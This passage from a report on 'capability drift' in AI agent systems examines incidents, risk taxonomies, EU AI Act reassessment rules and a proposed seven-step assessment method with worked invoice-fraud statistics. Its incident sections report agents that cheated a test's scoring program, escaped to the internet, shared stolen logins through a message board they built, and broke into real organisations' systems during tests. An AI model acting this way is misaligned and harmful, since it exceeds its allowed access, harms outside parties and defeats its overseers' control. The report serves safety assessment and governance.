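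METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

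| Component | How it mattered | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Command line and code execution | Let agents write and run programs | OpenAI supplied it |
| Package store | Carried messages and gave a route to the internet | OpenAI supplied it |
| Shared login to the store | Let agents in separate runs use the first message board | OpenAI supplied it, then removed it from new work |
| Message board | Spread techniques, files and logins between runs | The agents made it |
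| Hugging Face users' logins | Gave access to outside accounts | The agents found them online |

Part of this was capability drift as defined in this report, because the agents added new components, the message board and the stolen logins, while the system was running. On 10 July, one agent found 14 logins and posted them to the board, where agents in other runs could get them. An assessment of one agent in one environment would not have covered hundreds of agents that share what they find.

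The escape to the internet is harder to classify. The flaws in the store already existed when the agents started, so a sufficiently skilled agent could have reached the internet from the beginning. The error was therefore in OpenAI's baseline picture of the system, rather than growth beyond that baseline. An assessor could not have written a composition rule for an unknown flaw, but could have assumed that the agents might take over any service they could contact. That assumption would have put the internet in the closure from the start.

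A change in the model itself may also have mattered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was the main driver of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but similar scale doesn't show that the two models had similar skills or habits. The technical report adds that, while the earlier message board and internet access were available, OpenAI was training the agents that rebuilt the board in July. Those agents could have learned during training to look for such channels, which would be learning in the model, as in the CodeBot example, rather than drift.

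A model also may not use a route that is available to it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A model that reported that the task was impossible and stopped would have left the same components unused.

To separate these causes, OpenAI could rerun the same weights in a sealed copy of the environment, once with a store that agents can write to and once without. It could also test an older model there, and a version of the research model trained without the message board. The published accounts contain no such comparisons. The outside investigators could not reconstruct the whole history either, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The first message board, the first escape and the training that may have shaped the July agents all fall outside those dates.

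### Whether composition explains the break-in

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) makes the strongest claim that combining capabilities creates risk. His September preprint compares the Hugging Face break-in with incidents at Anthropic and Google, and argues that no single capability explains it. He attributes the risk to the combination of a command line, package infrastructure, shared credentials, reachable services, lasting shared storage, public web resources and large reasoning budgets. He argues that controls that each look acceptable can together leave a way out.

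In its weak form, this claim is surely right. An agent with a command line but no connected service would have had no way to break out, and the package store did nothing until an agent used it. But nearly every attack on a computer network needs several things at once, so the weak form is little help to an assessor deciding which combinations to look for.

The record gives one reason to doubt the stronger reading, that the listed components were all necessary. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work before the July tests, yet the agents built another message board and escaped within days, so at least one item on the list seems to have been replaceable. This evidence is confounded because OpenAI changed other things at the same time and the July agents had trained alongside the earlier board. Still, it suggests that removing one component from a known route may achieve little while the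 agent can find another.

Raftari's list also leaves out the model. The same components might have been harmless with a model that couldn't find new security flaws, or one that stayed within its task. In the skill experiments by Xie and colleagues, changing the model while keeping the same two skills removed the harm. Raftari also gives weight to causes other than composition, including nearly impossible tasks, warnings that nobody acted on, and divided responsibility within the company.

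He ran no comparison and relies largely on accounts by the companies involved, so he doesn't claim forensic independence. He does propose experiments that could test his view by separately varying the tools, the shared storage, the time allowed and the difficulty of the task, and counting how often agents cross a boundary. He predicts, for instance, that giving each run its own login and storage will reduce the spread of techniques between agents. Until someone runs these experiments, composition is a reasonable description of the route the agents took, but the evidence doesn't show that it mattered more than the model.

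### Tests with an open connection

Raftari, drawing on the companies' statements and press reports, describes tests at Anthropic and Google that were meant to be offline but had a live internet connection, so agents didn't have to break out of the test environment to get online.

Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test sessions. An outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment. The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, and some of them broke into real systems. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. In another, a model published a malicious package to a public software library during what it thought was an exercise. In a further case, an internal research model recognised that its target was real and stopped.

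Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during tests in May, after guessing one password and finding other login details online. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, but only after it had gained access. The company hasn't published a technical report, so outsiders can't check how much the model understood or what it accessed.

These look like configuration errors. If the connection was open from the start, the recorded baseline was false and nobody added a component later. Campbell's comparison of running components with approved ones would still catch the discrepancy, provided it measured the actual connection rather than relying on the configuration file. A rule that requires reassessment after each change would miss it, because nothing changed. If someone had opened the connection after a correct assessment, the same breach would have been drift.

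The models' conduct also mattered, since at least one model stopped before doing harm. There is no figure for how many sessions gave a model a live connection with which it could have attacked a real system. Three incidents in 141,006 sessions is not a meaningful rate if most of those sessions really were offline. The count was also incomplete, since in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed because it left out the relevant sessions.

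### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had combined its model with ordinary tools in an espionage campaign. Unlike the test incidents, this was deliberate misuse. Stein cites cyber espionage in 2025 as an example of what people can do with general-purpose code-execution tools, which are among the most common tools that programmers give to agents.

It is unclear whether this counts as drift, because the attackers assembled their own system and nobody had assessed it. The only earlier assessment was Anthropic's testing of the model. If its evaluators had given the model similar tools and foreseen such an attack, the campaign was what Goemans and colleagues call a mitigation failure. If they had used weaker tools and missed the model's ability to carry one out, the campaign was an elicitation failure.

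To decide between them, one would compare Anthropic's pre-release results with what the attackers' set-up could do. Measuring how much the model added would require a different comparison, between the same attackers with and without it. Skilled attackers with the same ordinary tools could have done some of the work themselves, perhaps more slowly.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports start with a harm and trace its causes. An investigator who finds that a shared login was used in a break-in will list it as a cause, but may never look at the thousands of systems with shared logins where nothing happened. Without comparing those systems, the investigator can show that a combination was part of one failure but can't estimate how dangerous it usually is.

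Companies also influence which cases become public. Google reportedly didn't disclose the Gemini incidents at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and could redact the report, although METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR's three investigators had six days on site. Drift that makes an assistant more useful, or that nobody has exploited yet, doesn't produce an incident report.

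METR has proposed a fuller standard for investigations, according to The Decoder. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether the agents colluded or tried to deceive people. They should also look for the root cause, including whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training. Checking for a link to training would help to separate drift from changes in the model, which the Hugging Face reports do not distinguish.

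The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in security tests with safeguards turned off, not in ordinary company systems. Stein mentions agents in everyday use that deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to tools that could take irreversible actions. These cases would involve drift if the agents gained those tools after their last assessment, but Stein doesn't say whether they did.

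An investigator could answer that question by comparing two dated lists of components, one from the last assessment and one from the day of the incident. A small company could keep such lists for its office assistant. If it did, even a minor leak could be better evidence about drift than the break-in at Hugging Face.

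## What risk taxonomies, laws and company frameworks say

When the company with the office assistant adds a web tool, its managers might look for a law or standard on whether to assess the assistant again. A useful one would cover the risk that added or combined components can create, and would make a change of components a reason for a new assessment. Several taxonomies include this risk. The EU's AI Act requires reassessment after certain changes, but only for some uses of AI. Its definition of those changes doesn't mention tools, and the requirement won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

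### Where taxonomies place the risk

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inherent from extrinsic capabilities. Inherent capabilities belong to the AI itself, whether they were trained deliberately or emerged unplanned. Extrinsic capabilities come from external tools such as plugins, and they become riskier as the tools improve and the AI becomes more closely connected to them.

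The same catalogue separates isolated failures from system failures, in which harm comes from the interaction of components rather than a fault in any one of them. Its example is the brief stock market crash of 2010, which resulted partly from trading algorithms that each worked as intended. The contract leak involves both an extrinsic capability and a system failure, so an assessor could classify it without a new category. Gipiškis and colleagues think there is no obviously best way to sort risk sources, and that a complete list matters more than its organisation. They deliberately describe safety measures without prescribing when to use them, so the entries contain no trigger for reassessment.

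Other taxonomies sort risks by the harm they cause. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) divides them into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, long-term social effects, and catastrophic or existential risks. None is specifically about composition, but the paper says that risks can build up across permissions, tool connections and workflows, and that the level of risk doesn't depend on model size alone.

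For uses with low urgency and limited consequences, the World Internet Conference recommends reassessment after use expands substantially, the system moves into a high-impact setting, or a cluster of similar incidents occurs. The office assistant could gain its web tool without meeting any of these conditions, since the same staff would use it for the same work and no incidents would have occurred yet.

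The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, groups risks mainly into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A leak by the assistant could be malicious use if an outsider provoked it, or a malfunction if nobody did. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that the international report now gives much more space to agents. The international report finds that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails, and that interactions between agents add further risks.

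Reid and colleagues come closer to naming capability drift. Among their concerns are groups of agents that acquire collective capabilities which no single agent has and nobody responsible for them approved. Their analysis covers only failures that arise between two or more agents, so it would include the assistant's link to a payments agent but not its web tool. They divide deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share:

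- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when the company runs both the assistant and the payments agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. The payments agent might belong to a bank, for instance.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

The available controls and the people who can apply them differ between tiers. The company can disconnect its own payments agent, but it can't inspect the bank's agent unless the bank agrees. The report is a guide for analysis. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the Australian government to anything.

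GovTech Singapore's framework, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, suits the web tool better because it links controls to what a system can do. An operator who reapplied it in March would find that the assistant could now send information to outside websites, and would have to choose controls for that. But the operator has to remember to reapply it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on compliance, argues that no EU instrument requires a risk taxonomy for compound AI systems. The AI Act does call for a taxonomy of the systemic risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. For a chain of agents from different providers, the Act requires each provider of a high-risk system to manage that system's risks, but no instrument specifies how to combine the results. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on impact assessment, has a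 similar gap. It calls for an organisation to identify the people its system affects, but an agent's assessment may omit people affected only by a sub-agent it delegates to.

The preprint proposes a taxonomy with four headings: errors that spread from agent to agent, unsafe collective behaviour by individually safe agents, unclear responsibility, and small changes that together take a system outside its assessed limits. The last is close to capability drift, although Nannini and colleagues have in mind long-running agents that change their own state, rather than operators who add tools. The lack of a required taxonomy, which they point out, doesn't leave the risk unregulated, because the duty to manage the risks of a high-risk system applies however those risks are classified.

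### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act regulates systems mainly by use. Before a company (the "provider") puts a high-risk system on the market, it must check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system reaches the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

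Suppose a company sells an assistant that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The assessment covered a tool for reading CVs and a tool for booking interviews.

- If the assistant merely chooses between these tools, it is working as assessed.
- If the company adds an unplanned tool that converts dates between time zones, compliance is probably unaffected, so the change is not substantial.
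- If the company adds an unplanned tool that searches applicants' social media, the rankings may become less accurate or more discriminatory. This is probably a substantial modification.

This legal test, like the working definition of capability drift, depends on what an assessment covered. Unlike the definition, it includes retraining and excludes harmless growth in capability.

Under Article 43(4), a provider can avoid a new assessment for changes that it determined in advance and documented in the first assessment. Listing future tools would not be enough, because Nannini and colleagues accept a behaviour as anticipated only if the provider also tested it and assessed its risks. They point out that *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *kⁿ* sequences, which is 3.2 million for 20 tools and five steps. A provider cannot test them all, but it could compute the closure of the planned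 catalogue or block a whole class of harm with one control. It is unclear whether regulators would accept either as sufficient.

The preprint treats new combinations of existing tools as part of the hardest case. An agent might go beyond its documented uses by combining tools the provider had already assessed. This is capability drift, but it may not legally count as a "change" to the system, since nobody altered it.

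Older product law doesn't settle the question. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, treats a software change as substantial if it alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changes or the risk rises, and someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. A web tool added in a software update could meet all three conditions. They are much harder to apply to an agent that writes itself a skill, because there is no update or new release. Nannini and colleagues consider this difficulty the deepest structural tension in the current rules. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidance on substantial modification, but no guidance addressed agents when they wrote in April 2026.

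If an agent finds tools while running, it may no longer use the ones its provider assessed. The Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the provider has no agreement with the publisher of a tool that the agent picks from a public registry. Most tool publishers fall outside the Act's categories, and the Act only encourages them to cooperate when there is no contract.

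### Whose additions count

The AI Act covers customers' additions. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. So does anyone who changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must still consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Summarising contracts and checking suppliers' prices are not high-risk uses, so adding the web tool to the office assistant triggers no new conformity assessment, even if the tool lets the assistant leak every contract in the folder. If the personnel department later has the assistant rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has added no tools. The trigger depends on what people use the system for, so it can miss capability drift, which depends on what the system can reach.

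Counting the systems in a composed arrangement can be hard. An agent that delegates to three sub-agents could be one system or four, depending partly on whether anyone sells the sub-agents separately. Replacing one sub-agent might therefore mean reassessing the whole arrangement or only the replacement. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself under the EU AI Act, which requires an outside assessor mainly for biometric systems.

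Other laws can apply as soon as a tool is connected. Nannini and colleagues suggest asking whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a smart product, publishes on an online platform, or operates in a regulated sector. If the assistant gains access to staff email, for example, data protection law and the rules on confidential communications can apply, whatever the assistant's risk class. A new component can create legal duties without requiring anyone to reassess it together with the other components.

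### When the duties apply

High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Nannini and colleagues wrote before the amendment and gave these dates only as negotiating positions. They also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently go on the EU market. That was premature, since by their own account the duties were not due to apply for another four months. Their reasoning may still hold once the duties start, because a provider can't show that its system complies if it can't tell whether the system has left its assessed limits. A change in the tool list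 is easier to trace than a gradual change in behaviour, if the provider keeps the list.

Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the cybersecurity of software products, including many agents that are not high-risk. Its duty to report vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and its full product requirements follow on 11 December 2027. The law is meant to protect systems from intrusion and manipulation, so it doesn't require agents to be harmless when they work normally.

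### Rules for models and company frameworks

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against attack and report incidents. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on such duties. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Connecting a tool uses no training compute, so by this measure a company could connect any number of tools to a model without taking on a developer's duties.

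The tools a model can use still matter to its developer. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation.

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. The Code covers models, including their systemic risks, while technical standards now being drafted cover high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues stress that neither can substitute for the other. They also find that the draft standards leave out three matters specific to agents: delegation between agents, memory that builds up across sessions, and tools discovered at runtime. A provider could therefore meet the standards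 and still have to work out for itself how to handle the additions most likely to cause drift.

AI companies' frameworks are also voluntary. The World Internet Conference says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta classify risk in theirs using model capabilities, safety assessments and capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for example at carrying out cyberattacks, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards.

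Like model testing, thresholds of this kind work better for gains in competence than for gains in access. To deal with access, a framework would have to cover customers' systems as well as the model.

The table lists the binding rules first. For documents without a formal trigger, it gives what their authors recommend.

| Document | Object assessed | Trigger | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | | | |
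| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A system and its intended purpose | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose | The provider, or whoever makes the change |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | The model | Duties pass to a customer that retrains it with over a third of the original compute (non-binding guideline) | The model's developer, or that customer |
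| **Voluntary** | | | |
| Company frameworks | Mainly the model's capabilities | Capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards | The developer |
| World Internet Conference | A use of AI in its setting | Much wider use, a high-impact setting or similar incidents | Whoever controls the relevant part |
| Reid and colleagues | Interactions between agents | Continuous governance, suited to the tier | The deploying organisation, then shared bodies |
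| GovTech Singapore | A system's capabilities | New capabilities need matching controls | The deploying organisation |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Sources of risk | None, by design | Readers decide |

### Developers or assemblers

The reasons for leaving assessment with model developers are mainly practical. One thorough test of a model benefits every company that uses it, and few of those companies could do the test themselves. Companies that build agents also publish little about safety. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 products and reports that fewer than 20 per cent of agent developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10 per cent report outside safety evaluations. Some of the others may run tests, but customers can't rely on unpublished results.

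Developers could also discourage or even prohibit customers from building highly autonomous systems with their models, as Gipiškis and colleagues recommended in 2024. Developers that now sell agents seem unlikely to follow this advice. It would also be an imprecise remedy for drift, because the office assistant can leak a contract with very little autonomy.

One argument for having those who assemble systems assess them is that they control what goes into them. The World Internet Conference argues that responsibility should reflect each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, as well as its access to information and ability to respond. The company chose the web tool, knows which folders the assistant can open, and can remove the tool or the folder access. To assess that combination, the developer would have to monitor activity inside its customers' systems,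 which many customers would reasonably refuse.

Splitting the assessment between the developer and the assembler seems better than leaving it all to either one. The developer can best measure competence and state which tools and budgets its tests used, while the assembler can best check access each time the components change. The AI Act partly supports this split, since the provider of a high-risk agent has to obtain the model's documentation and take the model's known limitations into account.

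Assemblers may not hear of every addition by users, tool publishers or partners. A company could require notice by contract, but only from suppliers it knows. It would also need a record of its own system, and few governments have set up support for such record-keeping. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information from 24 countries and found that only six had relatively stable arrangements for registering AI assets, auditing their activity and detecting anomalies.

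## How capability drift could be assessed

No published method fully covers the assessment of capability drift, but most of the parts exist in formal work on composition, software testing, and safety cases. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a document that lays out the evidence and reasoning for believing a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless they find the argument convincing.

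The same assumption makes sense for a system that has changed since its last assessment. Most of the steps below come from published sources, but the sequence is new to this report, and nobody has tried it on a real system.

### Seven steps

1. Record the baseline. The assessor lists the model, every component, the permissions and spending limits, and the controls in force. Buhl and colleagues ask for much of this in the part of a safety case that states its scope. Recording the version of each component is an addition made here.
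2. Name the harmful outcomes that matter. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory article from a Washington research institute, recommends specifying the outcome, who might bring it about, what they could already do, and which obstacle the AI removes.
3. List the known composition rules. The format is published, but *Safety is Non-Compositional* leaves learning rules from logs as an open problem, so people have to write them. The suggestion here is to ask those who know the work, such as accountants for payments, as well as security staff.
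4. Compute what the change adds to the system's reach, by comparing the closure before and after. This step is published. So is a shortcut for newly discovered rules: if the system lacks any of a rule's preconditions, its reach stays the same.
5. Test the changed system with serious elicitation. Testers give it the token budget a determined user could afford, a scaffold that keeps its earlier reasoning, and both ordinary and hostile requests. Evaluators already test models in similar ways. Repeating the tests after each significant change is part of the synthesis.
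6. Estimate likelihood and severity. The path-risk formula from Xie and colleagues, described earlier, covers part of this. The operator has to add how often the occasion arises and what each failure costs.
7. Set an expiry date and triggers for reassessment. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should state which changes it covers, which ones require an update, and how long it lasts.

Eliciting a harm and estimating its likelihood require separate tests. Elicitation tests whether the harm can happen at all, so testers may try anything, and one success is enough to show that it can. To estimate likelihood, testers need a sample of the ordinary tasks and attacks the system would face in use. A failure rate calculated from both kinds of run together would not accurately describe either kind.

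Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Xie and colleagues count only actual changes to simulated files, services or devices, so an agent that describes a harmful act does not fail. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared five models with and without benign skills on three benchmarks. The skills improved ordinary work, but they also led agents to take more unsafe actions on harmful requests, and the count of completed harmful tasks did not fully reflect this increase. It therefore seems sensible to record both unsafe actions and completed harmful tasks.

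### Four changes to an invoice assistant

Suppose a wholesaler uses an assistant to process invoices. In January it reads suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the order, and drafts a payment for a clerk to approve. The assessor names two harmful outcomes, money going to a fraudster and customer data leaving the company, and writes three rules:

- If the assistant can read outside email and edit supplier records, an outsider can change a supplier's bank details by sending a convincing email.
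- If an outsider can change bank details and the assistant can pay without a clerk, money can go to a fraudster.
- If the assistant can read customer records and send messages outside, customer data can leave the company.

In January, each outcome would require two additions to the system. Fraud would need the ability to edit supplier records and the ability to pay without a clerk, and a data leak would need access to customer records and a way to send them out.

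| Month | Change | What reach gains | Harmful outcomes in reach | Additions to the nearest | Largest payment without a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Baseline | – | 0 | 2 | None |
| March | Currency converter | Converting amounts | 0 | 2 | None |
| May | Supplier-record editor | Editing records; outsiders can change bank details | 0 | 1 | None |
| July | Automatic payment up to £500 | Paying without a clerk; fraud | 1 | 0 | £500 |
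| September | Limit raised to £20,000 | Larger payments | 1 | 0 | £20,000 |

The currency converter uses a table of rates stored on the company's own computer and sends nothing out. It matches no rule, so the wholesaler can install it after an ordinary check that it works.

The record editor doesn't make a harmful outcome possible either, but one more addition would now make fraud possible. The assessor should write this down, because whoever approves automatic payments in July may not know about the editor. The audit report proposed in *Safety is Non-Compositional* would omit this warning, because its list of near misses includes only capabilities that the system could add safely, and paying without a clerk isn't one of them. The wholesaler needs a list of the unsafe additions that the report leaves out.

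The July change makes fraud possible. The company could reject the change, or have someone phone the supplier before new bank details take effect. The phone call would leave fraud in the closure, so the baseline would have to record the call as a control and testers would have to confirm that staff make it.

Suppose the company goes ahead without the phone call. It receives 200 fraudulent requests a year to change bank details, and the assistant makes the change in six of 300 test runs with similar emails, or 2 per cent. Half of all invoices are within the old limit of £500. If each changed account receives one payment before anyone notices, the company can expect about two fraudulent payments a year, worth at most £1,000 together. In September nearly every invoice falls under the new limit, so the company can expect about four a year, worth up to £80,000 together.

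These estimates are rough even if the invented inputs are right. Six failures in 300 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, which in September means between one and nine fraudulent payments a year. The estimates are still precise enough to show that the September change, which added no tool, matters far more than the March change, which added one.

### How many runs a test needs

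The wholesaler uses one configuration at a time, so it can test each change with a few hundred runs. A company that lets every department choose from ten optional components has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations. Testing the baseline, each component alone and each pair would cover only 56 of them.

A test with no failures still leaves some risk. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* gives surgeons the same rule, so that they don't take a series of operations without complications as proof that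 a technique is safe.

| Configurations tested | Number | Runs, at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, single components and pairs | 56 | 16,800 |
| The same, plus groups of three | 176 | 52,800 |
| All | 1,024 | 307,200 |

The confidence level applies to each configuration separately. A configuration that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 runs, so if all 56 failed at that rate, two or three would probably pass. For 95 per cent confidence that all 56 bounds hold at once, each configuration needs about 700 runs, or some 39,000 in total. The runs also have to resemble real use, because 300 runs with the same email give a bound for that email only.

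A bound of 1 per cent is far too loose for the worst harms. Buhl and colleagues give, as an example of unacceptable risk, a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Ruling that out by a clean record alone would take about 30 million years of operation, summed over all copies of the system. A safety case for such a harm therefore has to argue that the system can't cause it or that some control would prevent it.

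Testing up to pairs misses any harm that needs three optional components, because the 56 configurations include none of the 120 possible groups of three. It can catch a harm with three preconditions if the baseline already includes one of them. The clinic's leak was of this kind, since the assistant could read patient records from the start.

Some evidence exists on how often three factors matter, but it comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two conditions caused most failures, and that progressively fewer required three or more. In one NASA database application, single values triggered 67 per cent of failures, combinations of up to two values 93 per cent, and combinations of up to three 98 per cent. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has found a failure that involved more than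 six factors.

This is a good reason to test small combinations first. But these were accidental faults in conventional programs, and someone attacking an AI agent would search for the rare combination that testers skipped. Even for conventional software, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) warn that testers can never know in advance how many factors must combine to trigger every fault.

Testers can reduce the number of runs with what NIST calls a covering array, which tests many pairs of components in each configuration. For ten components, six configurations are enough. One is the baseline, and each component goes into a different set of three of the other five. There are ten such sets, and any two overlap without being identical, so every pair of components appears together at least once and each member of the pair appears at least once without the other. At 300 runs per configuration, this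 takes 1,800 runs instead of 16,800.

But each of those five configurations contains six components, so a failure doesn't show which pair caused it, and one component may hide the effect of another, for example by distracting the agent. A covering array is therefore better for finding a problem than for estimating how often a particular pair causes one.

*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring the share of two-way, three-way and larger combinations that a set of tests covers. This figure can badly mislead when used to assess drift. Any three components have eight on-off settings, and the 56 configurations cover seven of them. Three-way coverage is therefore 87.5 per cent, but the tests never cover the setting with all three components installed.

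The closure can reduce the amount of testing needed. The company could use most of its runs to test configurations whose closure contains a harmful outcome. It could use the rest to test a random sample of the other configurations, looking for rules that nobody has written down.

### What to measure

The number of harmful outcomes within reach is the easiest measure to explain to a manager, but it depends on how the assessor lists them. If the wholesaler's assessor had listed fraud against British suppliers and fraud against foreign ones separately, the July change would have added two outcomes instead of one. The count also stayed the same in September, when the possible loss rose most.

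In the wholesaler's table, the number of additions needed to reach the nearest harmful outcome gives the earliest warning, because it is the only numerical column that changed in May. *Safety is Non-Compositional* calls a similar quantity acquisition distance, but its definition lets a system acquire the harmful capability directly, as a single addition, so nothing is ever more than one addition away. To be useful, the measure must count only components that someone could install.

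With that repair, the preprint's claim that one new rule can change the distance by no more than the number of results the rule has also fails. If the wholesaler's assessor discovered in January that the assistant's existing abilities were enough for fraud, adding that one rule, which has one result, would reduce the distance from two to zero. Both points come from a new check of the definitions, not from a published finding. A general-purpose tool can also shorten the distance. If staff could give the assistant control of a web browser logged in to the company's bank and supplier records, then from the start, fraud would have been only one addition away.

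Measuring the gain over the baseline has the advantage of using the system's actual behaviour, but it detects only changes the test covers. In May the assistant would probably have handled more invoices correctly, so a test of invoice handling would have recorded only an improvement. A weak baseline test inflates the measured gain, and refusals during the test hide it.

Worst-case damage distinguishes July from September, but it doesn't account for likelihood, and the worst case is almost unlimited for an agent with code execution and network access. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) applies two less extreme measures from finance to chains of AI agents. Value at risk is the loss that only a chosen small share of runs exceed, and conditional value at risk is the average loss within that worst share.

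Value at risk and conditional value at risk can give very different impressions. Suppose that 40 out of 10,000 invoices each lose £20,000. The value at risk at the 1 per cent level is zero, because fewer than one invoice in a hundred loses anything. The conditional value at risk is £8,000, the average loss over the worst 100 invoices. An operator who worries about rare, expensive failures should use the conditional measure.

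Shabadi and Alur also show how to divide a risk budget among agents. If a company accepts a 1 per cent chance of a serious loss from two agents working in sequence, it can allow each of them 0.5 per cent, since the combined chance can't exceed the sum. If the two agents fail independently, the combined chance is 0.9975 per cent, so the sum overstates the risk only slightly. It overstates the risk more if they tend to fail together. An algorithm searches for the best division and the safest chain. In simulated navigation and carrying tasks, its estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended level. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, and none was a language model with tools.

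The method's main limitation for assessing drift is that it takes the loss of a chain to be the largest loss of any single agent in it. An agent that reads customer records and an agent that posts to the web may each score zero, even if together they leak the records. The method registers the leak only if someone gave the posting agent a loss function that recognises confidential text. It can therefore help with the sixth step once the assessor knows about a dangerous path, but it won't find the path.

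These measures are more useful as separate figures than combined into one score, which would hide more than it explained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the gap between AI capability and human control as conceptual shorthand, because neither has an agreed scale. The wholesaler's figures have the same problem, since nobody can say how many pounds of possible loss equal one step towards a data leak.

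### Expiry dates and triggers

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer for the improvement expected from better scaffolds and prompts over one year. If the system improves by more than that, the developer has to prepare a new case. This approach suits gains in competence, which testers can often track as a rising score, but not gains in access, because a single login can enable a system to cause a harm it couldn't cause before.

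For access, an operator could use the distance to the nearest harm as the buffer. If that harm is three additions away, any two additions are safe under the known rules. In January, the wholesaler could have let staff install one approved type of tool without a review. After May, it should have checked every addition first. This rule is the report's own proposal, and it is only as reliable as the list of composition rules.

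The operator should also reassess the system after any of these events, whether or not the law requires it:

- Someone adds, updates or removes a component. Removal matters because the component may have been a safeguard.
- Someone raises a limit or widens a permission.
- The operator changes the model or its token budget.
- A test, an incident or another company's report reveals a new composition rule.
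- A control fails, or someone turns it off.

CSIS recommends reassessment after material changes in *model* performance, but none of the wholesaler's four changes would have triggered it. Not every trigger requires a full round of tests. Recomputing the closure takes seconds and would have been enough in March.

An expiry date covers changes that no trigger catches. Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example, which seems too long for a system that relies on outside tools. Bharti found that about 12 per cent of entries in the MCP registry changed within 30 days. If a system used ten typical servers that changed independently, the chance of at least one change in that time would be 72 per cent. Many systems will see fewer changes, and many changes are harmless. Still, an operator that can't keep its tools at fixed versions should probably compare its component list with the baseline monthly,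 even if it repeats the full tests only once or twice a year.

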